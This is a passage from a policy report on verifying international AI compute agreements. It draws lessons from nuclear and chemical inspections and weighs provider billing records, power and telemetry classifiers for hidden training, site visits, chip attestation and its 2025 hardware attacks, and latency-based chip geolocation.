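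The drug quotas are based on a similar calculation, but it uses figures that the companies supply, while the IAEA also takes its own measurements. Under the 1972 text, countries should also investigate when the sender and receiver of a shipment measure different amounts. A compute authority could likewise investigate if a provider reported renting 1,000 chips to a customer and the customer reported receiving 700.

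### Who sees what the inspectors learn

In 1967, before the nuclear inspection system existed, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that inspectors would learn their companies' trade secrets, while the nuclear powers' companies would escape inspection.

The 1972 text limits what the IAEA may ask for to the minimum it needs. The agency may give particular facts to its governing board and to staff who need them, but it may not share what it learns with anyone else. It may publish summaries only if the countries concerned agree. A country may reject an individual inspector. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read the design documents on the country's premises and leave them there, provided they can return to them. An auditor could read A's contract at the provider's premises on the same terms.

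Nuclear safeguards also include an exemption that a compute treaty might have to omit. A country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its agreements allow, such as a submarine reactor. It must declare how much material it is withdrawing and promise not to make weapons from it, but the inspecting agency learns no classified details of the activity. A similar exemption for military data centres would protect their secrets, but a country could use it to hide almost any forbidden training run.

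Written promises of secrecy have not reassured Iran, which has kept inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the US State Department recently offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward could lead inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Iran's suspicion has a precedent in Iraq, where US intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, The Washington Post reported in 1999.

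### A green light or a red light

Inspecting a warhead is harder because even the raw measurements are secret. A warhead's gamma rays can reveal its contents and something of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes such a measurement inside a closed case and shows only yes or no, usually as a green or red light.

The two sides first agree on a question, such as whether a container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors test the detector on unclassified samples, some above the limit and some below. The host then puts the secret container in front of the detector. A computer inside the detector's case compares the measurement with the limit, lights one lamp to show the result, and erases the data.

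The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and American laboratories demonstrated one to Russian visitors in 2000. Britain and Norway began building another in 2007. Inspectors have not yet used one routinely on warheads under any arms-control treaty.

The host fears a hidden memory or transmitter in the device that would leak its secrets, and the inspectors fear a hidden switch that lets the host turn the light green. Whoever made the electronics, or handled them last, could have added either. Taking the device apart afterwards would help, but a host won't let inspectors take home a machine that has just measured a real warhead.

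A partial remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home for dissection. This works only if someone can tell whether a dissected chip has been tampered with, so in 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was used in the Apple II. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

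Glaser and other researchers at Princeton had earlier tried to avoid electronics at the point of measurement. They used detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that an item matching the reference brings every detector to the same total. If the item doesn't match, inspectors see that the totals differ. A 2016 experiment used this method to distinguish between arrangements of metal cubes. But the method needs a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, and a host could offer a fake at the start.

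Checking which model ran on A's chips takes a computer, probably a powerful one, rather than a gel. This makes the old difficulty of trusting the inspection equipment worse. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers proving that advanced chips haven't been tampered with an unsolved problem and proposes a design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust.

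### What a chemical plant may cover up

Chemical inspectors visit ordinary factories. Companies tell their government when they produce or use listed chemicals, or certain others above set amounts, and the government declares this to the OPCW each year. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Before the pandemic, 241 a year was the usual number, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The 2027 figure may have changed, because member states were due to consider revisions to that year's programme on 23 November 2026, as TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at 210 inspections a year, visits to the average plant would be more than 20 years apart. The OPCW inspects plants more often if they handle riskier chemicals.

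Under the convention's Confidentiality Annex, staff can see only the information they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A commission can hear disputes between a country and the organisation about leaks. However, member states routinely receive each other's declarations because they want to judge compliance for themselves. The IAEA's rule on sharing declarations is much stricter. If a compute treaty followed the chemical model, the facts in A's declaration could reach the government of a rival's home country.

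The annex lets a country protect confidential information as long as it still demonstrates compliance to inspectors. This approach is called managed access. The convention spells out managed-access techniques for "challenge" inspections, which one member can demand at almost any site in another. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, but the techniques are also useful on routine visits.

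A hypothetical plant makes 50 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that is one chemical step from mustard gas. The company makes a dye by a secret process in the next hall. The plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. When the inspectors arrive, staff brief them for up to three hours and say which areas they consider sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Staff may put away the dye recipes, log off the computers in that hall and cover its control panels with a cloth.

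The company can't cover the thiodiglycol line. Inspectors follow the chemical from the delivery bay through the pipes and reaction vessels to storage and waste treatment, and compare the plant's production and sales records with its declaration. If they find a pipe running from the thiodiglycol tank into the hall where the dye process is covered, the company may still refuse to show the whole process, but it has to explain the pipe. It could lift part of the covering, let one inspector follow the pipe, or offer a sample from the far end.

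Plant staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch. The OPCW's portable instrument separates the chemicals in a sample and compares them with a library. Its software can run in a "blinded" mode that displays only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the ingredients of a commercial dye, for example, never appear on the screen. This is a kind of information barrier, and it works in practice partly because a list of forbidden molecules exists. Nobody has a comparable list of forbidden computations, and two programs that do the same thing may share almost no code.

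### Sites that nobody declared

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have been better at checking what countries declare than at finding what they leave out. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had an agreement with the IAEA. According to an IAEA account, the agency's system had focused mainly on what countries declared, and the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Even so, in 2024 the IAEA concluded for only 75 of the 190 countries where it worked that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the rest, it could vouch only for declared material or for particular facilities.

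Syria declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. Information since given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 allowed the OPCW to visit 20 of these places, interview people who worked on the programme and obtain more than 50,000 pages of documents from the new authorities (OPCW, 2026). In August 2026, 42 munitions were destroyed, which Britain welcomed in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

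Much of what inspectors learned about secret nuclear and chemical sites came from witnesses and documents. They may discover a customer's undeclared second cluster the same way, through an engineer who worked on it or an invoice for it. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These approaches need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues don't know how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know of the cheating and how loyal those people are.

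### Uranium and chip-hours

These methods may carry over to computing because bomb material and advanced chips both have few sources. Bomb material comes from a few kinds of plant, which are expensive and hard to hide, and advanced chips come from a handful of companies. Chips are in one respect easier to track, because they have serial numbers and can be counted exactly, whereas plutonium is hard to measure exactly because its dust sticks to the inside of pipes. But someone has to keep the count from the start, and the Malaysian government is still trying to find out who imported the country's chips.

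The comparison with nuclear inspections gets weaker once the chips are in use. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment, and a cotton swipe from a wall can pick up particles years after the work stopped. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same a month later as one that answered customers' questions. The electricity it used has dissipated as heat, and its owner can copy the trained model to a drive and take it elsewhere. Unless somebody recorded the work as it happened, there may be nothing left to inspect. Chemical plants are a closer match, since the same vessels can make a pesticide or a weapon, but chemical production leaves residues.

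The amount of computing that poses a danger also falls as programmers learn to do more with the same chips, so a treaty that limits computing would have to keep lowering the limit. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, depends on physics and changes little.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are aware of these objections but still fairly optimistic. They assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover secret military work. They still conclude that rules on data-centre computing, which nobody can verify today, could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and send the evidence to a separate data centre that all sides have inspected,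 which would analyse it without revealing it. They argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, and point out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet.

The internet example doesn't fully support the argument. When a browser checks a bank's website, it confirms that the site holds the right secret key, but not what the bank's computers are doing. If small data centres also have to be checked, the number of sites could far exceed the roughly 1,300 that the IAEA covers.

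Baker and colleagues propose something closer to material accounting. Sensors would estimate how much computing a cluster did in total, and the declared jobs would have to add up to it. Checking this requires an estimate of how efficiently each job should run, which they list among the unsolved problems. If A overstates what its chatbot needs by 10 per cent, it frees the equivalent of 100 chips, or 216,000 chip-hours in 90 days, and the totals still match. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in verification by using several independent methods that compensate for each other's weaknesses, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough against covert AI development even if they were accurate, and wants evidence on individual jobs.

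On the present evidence, the optimists have shown a plausible route, but the nuclear record gives reason to doubt their timetable. Governments have spent decades developing information barriers to answer a narrow question, yet the barriers still aren't routinely used on warheads. Computing has one advantage, which is that secure chips have a mass commercial market, unlike warhead detectors.

Neither treaty lets inspectors force their way in. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* stated that the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, which before the 2025 attacks included an estimated 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The agency's board may report a country and seek penalties without proof of diversion, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nothing was diverted.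 Baker and colleagues note that a compute treaty could likewise treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If Iran reopened its sites, inspectors could still look for the uranium and weigh it. But if a computing provider switched off its monitors for a month, inspectors who returned later would have no way to measure what its chips did in that time.

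## Evidence from provider records, power meters and site visits

Cloud providers record much of their chips' activity in real time because they need the data to bill customers and keep the machines running. For customer A, the records would show 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours. An auditor can use this to estimate how much computing A used. The records are weaker evidence of the type of computing, and they are of little use if the chips aren't where the provider says they are.

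### From chip-hours to FLOP

To turn chip-hours into an amount of work, the provider multiplies the chips' peak FLOP per second by utilisation, seconds and the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches on average. For A's 1,000 H100s, at their 16-bit peak speed and 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the total is

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 1,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

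An auditor can check the number of seconds and chips against a contract, but the 40 per cent may be a guess. At 20 per cent the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60 per cent it would be 4.6 × 10²⁴. If a law required a report above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, A would have to file one if its provider assumed 40 per cent, but not 38.

Even the peak speed is open to interpretation. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation over 90 days. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips, so they must have assumed a much slower chip. An H100 is also twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which many companies use for inference. A reporting form therefore has to specify the peak speed and the number format, or two honest providers could report very different totals for the same job.

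The provider can replace the guess with measurements. Heim and colleagues suggest using counters on the chips, the flow of data to and from their memory, and power consumption, which is less precise because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work. The provider could easily pick the wrong counter, such as the "GPU utilization" figure that Nvidia's software displays. That figure is the share of time in which the chip was doing any work at all. A chip generating a chatbot's answers can be busy nearly all the time and still reach only a small part of its peak speed, because it keeps waiting for data from memory. Using that figure in the formula could overstate A's FLOP several times over.

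A default utilisation figure can also hide secret training from an auditor. Suppose A's chatbot runs at 20 per cent utilisation and its secret training at 40 per cent. A would use 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chatbot ran on all 1,000 chips, and 2.0 × 10²⁴ if 300 of them were switched to training. A provider that assumed 40 per cent throughout would report 3.1 × 10²⁴ in both cases.

### An audit every six months

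Avellar and Grunewald propose a half-yearly audit in which the provider collects its allocation logs, which list the chips each customer had and when, along with its bills and any readings of utilisation or power. The provider calculates the FLOP for each job, adds them up for each customer and checks the totals against the chip-hours it billed. It then sends the totals, with supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor.

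If the log showed 1,000 chips assigned to A and the bills covered only 700, the auditor would find 648,000 unbilled chip-hours and could ask who had used them. This comparison works well against mistakes or a customer who has bribed one employee, but poorly against a dishonest provider, because the provider writes both the logs and the bills. The auditor could compare the bills with payments into the provider's bank account, but a company that trains models on its own chips may not bill itself.

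The timetable suits long projects better than short rentals. A's 90 days run from 1 October to 29 December, so a report on the second half of the year would reach BIS after A had left.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as "Medium", meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They rate it "Relatively Invasive" for the access it needs. Both ratings are their own judgement, not test results, and they class the audit as novel, so it has no track record. The second rating seems generous, because they reserve it for methods that don't give outsiders continuing access to proprietary operational data, and a half-yearly file of A's usage records arguably gives them that. They would limit the intrusion by auditing only customers above a certain number of chip-hours in countries where forbidden use is most likely.

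Some rules can be checked with less information. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If that means 49 per cent of chip-hours, an auditor could check it from bills and ownership records without estimating utilisation.

### Telling training from inference

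Workload classification means inferring a job's type from external signs. In large-scale training, the chips all work through a batch of data, exchange results, adjust the model's weights and start again. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to stand out by their tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, fairly constant utilisation, regular communication between chips and limited internet traffic. A chatbot's workload varies with user demand, so A's chips would be busy in the evening and quiet at four in the morning. They would also exchange messages with the shops' websites all day.

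A's cluster is too small for its provider to identify by the number of chips, so the provider would have to rely on the other signs. Earlier classifiers had distinguished ten kinds of AI job with 95 per cent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centres, because the tests had mostly used standardised jobs on a few kinds of machine. An error rate of 5 per cent could also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

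Experiments on hidden training are few and recent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables to sample the current ten million times a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but recorded the permitted work first and looked for departures from it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre.

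| Experiment | Data | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of samples classified correctly; 3.1% of other work mistaken for training | 43% correct on a disguise new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% correct on ordinary work | 48–88% of training detected under one new disguise; at least 98% with an extra rule |
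| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one H200 running small models | At least 99.9% of hidden-training samples flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | No detection of one hidden run after training had contaminated the reference recording |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute samples missed; at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

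False alarms matter as much as detections. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent applied to an honest customer A, about 30 of its 1,000 chips would appear to be training at any moment. A verifier would have to wait until the same chips were flagged repeatedly. The classifier can be set either to catch more training or to raise fewer false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want more detections and a provider to want fewer alarms about paying customers, so the authority should probably choose the setting.

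Disguises fool the classifier mainly when they are new. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each. The retrained classifier recognised every disguise in its training data and averaged 92 per cent against disguises left out of it, including those whose designers had studied an earlier version. The disguises that were hardest to detect, in both their work and Gargiulo and Kulp's, mixed small weight updates into a large amount of inference.

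Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of disguising the work also reduce training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If A trained in secret on 300 chips, it would get only as much done as about 93 to 216 chips could without the disguise. A determined cheat could still find that worthwhile, but a large training run would take months longer.

### Who owns the sensor

Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. A customer who rents chips in the ordinary way can't easily falsify them, but the provider can because it controls the underlying system. The method is therefore better suited to a provider checking A than to an authority checking the provider. Rahman and Tajdari say an authority would need the chips to protect and sign their own readings.

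An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it inside the data centre and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one probe on one chip, and A has 1,000 chips.

Kimpson's method comes closest to checking a declaration, because it tests whether the chip is doing the declared work. It doesn't need to learn from examples of forbidden training. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless but undeclared video-compression job would also trigger one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

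The weak point is the reference recording. When Kimpson left one of the declared kinds of work out of it, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. But once training made up about 5 per cent of the recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on honest work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and make sure that nothing else was running. They would also have to spread it over several days, since a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. A might have to repeat all this whenever it changed its model.

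Nobody has published a comparable test on a working cluster of A's size. Kimpson's models had at most 168 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot's. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more evidence. Large clusters may therefore be easier to classify, but this needs to be tested on one with real customers.

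### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference hard to tell apart, even with perfect sensors. The model answers many practice questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answering the questions is inference. Only the weight adjustment is training in the older sense, and it may use a small share of the computing.

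The two steps can run on different chips. Suppose A used 270 of its 300 secret chips to answer practice questions and 30 to adjust the weights. A flawless classifier that looked at each chip separately would label 970 chips as inference and 30 as training. An auditor who counted only those 30 would report a tenth of the chips used to train the new model.

A might not even need separate chips to generate answers for training. If it scored the chatbot's conversations with shoppers and trained on them a week later, the chips doing the declared job would also be producing training data. A form could require A to count all computing whose output is used to change the weights, but power meters could not verify that count, because generating an answer draws the same power whether or not the answer is later used for training.

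The provider might notice the new weights on the network when the training chips send them to the chips that generate answers. For a model with 70 billion weights in 16-bit form, each copy is 140 gigabytes. Frequent transfers of that size would be a reason to ask questions, although a company that refines its chatbot every week would also make such transfers, but less often.

The experiments, as described, include none of this. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of training, all more conventional, and Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their types. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computing at the time of use. An authority could then fall back on total computing, which it can estimate without classifying the work.

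### The building's electricity

A meter on the power line into a data centre is easier to install and guard than a thousand probes. Training makes power rise and fall about once a second, as chips calculate and then exchange results. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so the rhythm drifts. Kimpson and colleagues tracked this drifting rhythm with a method from sonar. In their simulations, the method needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record one figure for every 15 or 30 minutes, would average out the rhythm.

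The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step. This hid training in most five-minute samples, but in a small test it nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. Work other than training can also have a regular rhythm. If A ran its chatbot overnight on 200,000 product descriptions, the steady sequence of batches could look like training.

These simulations assume that one job takes 90 per cent of the AI computing power behind the meter. A's secret training would use 300 chips in a building that may hold 10,000, most of them rented by other customers, so the results don't show that a meter at the entrance could detect it. A meter on A's own racks would be more likely to detect it.

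Malaysia wants to use power figures for the simpler purpose of checking whether imported chips are still in the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power figures cannot give an accurate count. H100s and H200s are rated at 700 watts and B200s at 1,000, but chips often draw less than their rating. Processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling also draw power. Operators may also store chips for a long time before installing them.

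The resulting error is large. If an H100 draws 450 to 700 watts, other computer equipment adds 30 to 60 per cent, and cooling and other overheads add 10 to 40 per cent to the total, a reading of one megawatt could mean anything from about 640 to 1,550 chips. At a larger site, all of A's hardware could go undetected within a similar margin.

Power figures can still expose a crude lie. A site can't run 10,000 H100s on 300 kilowatts, as its operator might claim. Malaysia plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use, which would make it more expensive to keep a nearly empty building as cover. Tom's Hardware argues that authorities need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips if they want an actual count.

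### What the readings reveal about A

A rival could learn a lot about A's business from detailed logs, even if they contain no messages. If each chip answers two messages a second, hourly activity gives a rough count of conversations. The busiest hours suggest which countries the shoppers live in, and a sudden fall in November suggests that A has lost a large shop. Network records may be worse, because the addresses that exchange data with A's chips could be a list of its customers.

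Providers also hold information about the people who manage the account. Heim and colleagues found that this can include their login locations, devices, languages and, through web cookies, sites they have visited. Providers share some of their records with other companies to prevent fraud, check credit and market their services, so those companies may have part of A's file before any authority asks for it.

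Fast physical measurements carry a different risk, because a probe meant to protect A's secrets from a human inspector could end up recording them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from how a model routes its work internally. Rahman and Tajdari call their own readings privacy-preserving because their software never touches weights or data. That doesn't address what a skilled analyst could infer from the readings, and Heim and colleagues caution that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

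The safest course is to measure power only as often as the question requires. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, and Rahman and Tajdari succeeded with one reading a second. A sealed computer on the provider's premises could analyse the readings, delete them and release only an alarm or a daily total. Ninety daily totals would be enough to audit the quantity of computing used. They would hide which hours were busy but still reveal the Christmas peak.

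### Looking at the racks

Someone has to visit the site to confirm that the chips exist. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list and take photographs as a record. Export filings are a poor substitute for the company's list, because they show how many chips arrived over the years but not how many are there now.

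Inspectors can detect a large shortfall quickly by checking a random sample. If 300 of A's 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked ten would find at least one missing 97 per cent of the time. If only ten were missing, they would have to check 100 to find at least one missing about 65 per cent of the time.

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits "High" for effectiveness, but a visit can fail if the host is dishonest. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, and alleged that the scheme included misleading inspectors. Super Micro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the people they meet and to confirm that the equipment works.

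Officials may also visit a site without investigating it. The Straits Times reported that Malaysia's trade ministry described any official visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as regular monitoring.

Site visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. In a cheaper version, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this version "Medium", partly because AI can now generate convincing live video.

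Inspectors and cameras may see more than A's racks. In a shared building, other tenants' names may be on the doors of their enclosures, and the amount of equipment inside suggests the size of their business. The operator could cover the names and lead inspectors directly to the sampled racks, as a chemical plant may cover an unrelated production line. Inspectors would still need a way to reach any rack they suspected was part of A's cluster. For chips whose serial numbers are inconclusive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching the chip on and having it identify itself cryptographically.

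## Evidence from the chips themselves

A chip can identify itself with a secret key that its maker puts into it at the factory. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that the maker has certified. A valid signature shows that the message came from a genuine chip, as long as nobody has copied the secret key. Nobody can produce the signature without the key, which makes it harder to forge than a printed serial number. Attestation also uses the key to report on the chip's software.

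### From a built-in key to a pass or fail

When the chip starts, it computes a hash, called a measurement, of the firmware that controls it. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with the measurement, so an operator can't reuse an old report. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of hashes of approved software.

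Nvidia uses this procedure in Fleet Intelligence, its free service for monitoring data-centre chips. A small program on each server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values created when it built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass means the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It doesn't identify the job, so a chip could pass whether it was used for customer A's chatbot or for secret training.

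Fleet Intelligence can monitor A's H100s but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s can sign reports through a separate feature, Nvidia's confidential computing, which also hides the work from the machine's operator.

### Proving that the work was inference with model X

A needs a trusted execution environment to prove what job ran. The hardware prevents even the server's operating system from accessing this environment's memory, and measures the program that runs inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model this way. One common arrangement uses a protected environment on the server's main processor and another on the accelerator, and encrypts the traffic between them.

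Suppose A and a registry agree on an inference program. An auditor has read it and found no code that changes a model's weights. The check could then go as follows:

1. The provider starts the program in the protected part of the main processor, which measures it.
2. The program checks the accelerator's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it.
3. A's own key server checks the reports from both and releases the key to the encrypted weights.
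4. The program decrypts the weights, hashes them and compares the result with a commitment that A deposited earlier for model X.
5. Shoppers' messages arrive encrypted, and only the protected environment holds the key to read them.
6. Each day the program signs a statement listing the commitment to model X, the chips and the hours of work.

The provider carries encrypted traffic, so it can see the volume and timing of the traffic but not the prompts or weights. The registry gets a short code for the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system to protect secrets, so the commitment and the daily statement are additions to it.

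The code could also help with completeness. If A ran the same model at two providers, the registry would receive the same code twice and could add the rentals together without knowing A's name. But A could avoid this by changing a single weight, which would produce a different code.

Protecting the job also removes some of the provider's evidence. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, accelerators turn off debugging and measurement features, such as performance counters, while they process protected data. A provider that relied on those counters to tell training from inference would have to use power readings or trust the attestation instead.

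The registry has to trust several things that it can't easily check for itself:

| What the registry relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The chip makers' certification of keys | A maker, or a thief with its master key, certifies a fake chip |
| The firmware | A flaw lets the operator read protected memory or alter a measurement |
| The secret key in each chip | Someone extracts it and signs false reports elsewhere |
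| The list of approved software | A version with a known flaw stays on it |
| A's inference program | The auditor missed code that saves conversations or changes weights |

The makers can fix flawed firmware, but an operator who wants to cheat may reinstall the old version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), H100s appear to have protection against this, but it is probably too weak, so a treaty might need new chips. The registry also depends on more than one manufacturer, since the main processor usually comes from Intel or AMD.

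### The cost in speed

For a chatbot, the protection reduces performance only slightly. In 2024 researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, tested language models on an H100 and measured a performance loss of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests. Large models with long inputs lost almost nothing. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent in 2025. The accelerator calculates at its usual speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on the way in and out. At a 7 per cent loss, A would need about 1,075 chips to do the work of 1,000.

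Training can be much slower because the chips exchange results at every step. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that a training step on four protected Nvidia chips took eight times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips, whose hardware encrypts the links between them, run at nearly full speed.

Those links matter for inference too. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so A would have to spread a 140-gigabyte model over at least two chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of links between accelerators out of their design.

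### The attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted signing keys from the protected environments of current server processors, which let them forge attestation reports. They also showed that forged reports could make an unprotected job appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke protections on servers with an older type of memory.

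Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and neither promised a patch at the time. Nvidia pointed to physical security at the data centre as a safeguard. A lasting fix would probably require new hardware, because the weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory.

That reply may satisfy an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and nosy employees, but it is much less useful to a registry. The company under inspection may own the building and have months alone with the machines, and it needs to extract only one key to start forging reports. Current attestation is therefore fairly good evidence when an honest provider checks A, since A never touches the hardware. A government checking a provider it distrusts would also need seals, cameras or its own guards around the servers.

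### Receipts from a second processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for this harder case. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world would go through this processor, which could read them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

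The guarantee processor can sign receipt-like statements about what its chip did. Processors can also recognise each other and combine their statements into a more general one. At 40 per cent utilisation, the receipts from one of A's chips would total about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 90 days, and those from all 1,000 chips about 3.1 × 10²⁴. The registry might receive only the claim that A used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without the exact total, the busy hours or the Christmas peak.

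A could leave some receipts out of the sum. One defence is to number them, so that a gap between 39 and 41 shows one is missing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses some of the parts needed, including secure meters, clocks and counters that can only go up. The report, based on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists resistance to tampering and the privacy of chip owners as open problems.

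The same device could enforce rules as well as check them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the chip unless the owner installs an update regularly, for example every three months. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could have the power to change the rules. A foreign customer might accept a device that counts its FLOP but refuse one that lets other governments stop its chatbot.

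Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. They described a design but had not built a working device. The idea is promising because they take physical attacks seriously, but nobody can rely on the enclosure until hostile experts have had a long time to try to open one.

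### Timing a reply from Johor

A chip's key can also help show where the chip is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of the round trip means at most 100 km of distance. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

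An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might mean distance, a congested network or deliberate delay.

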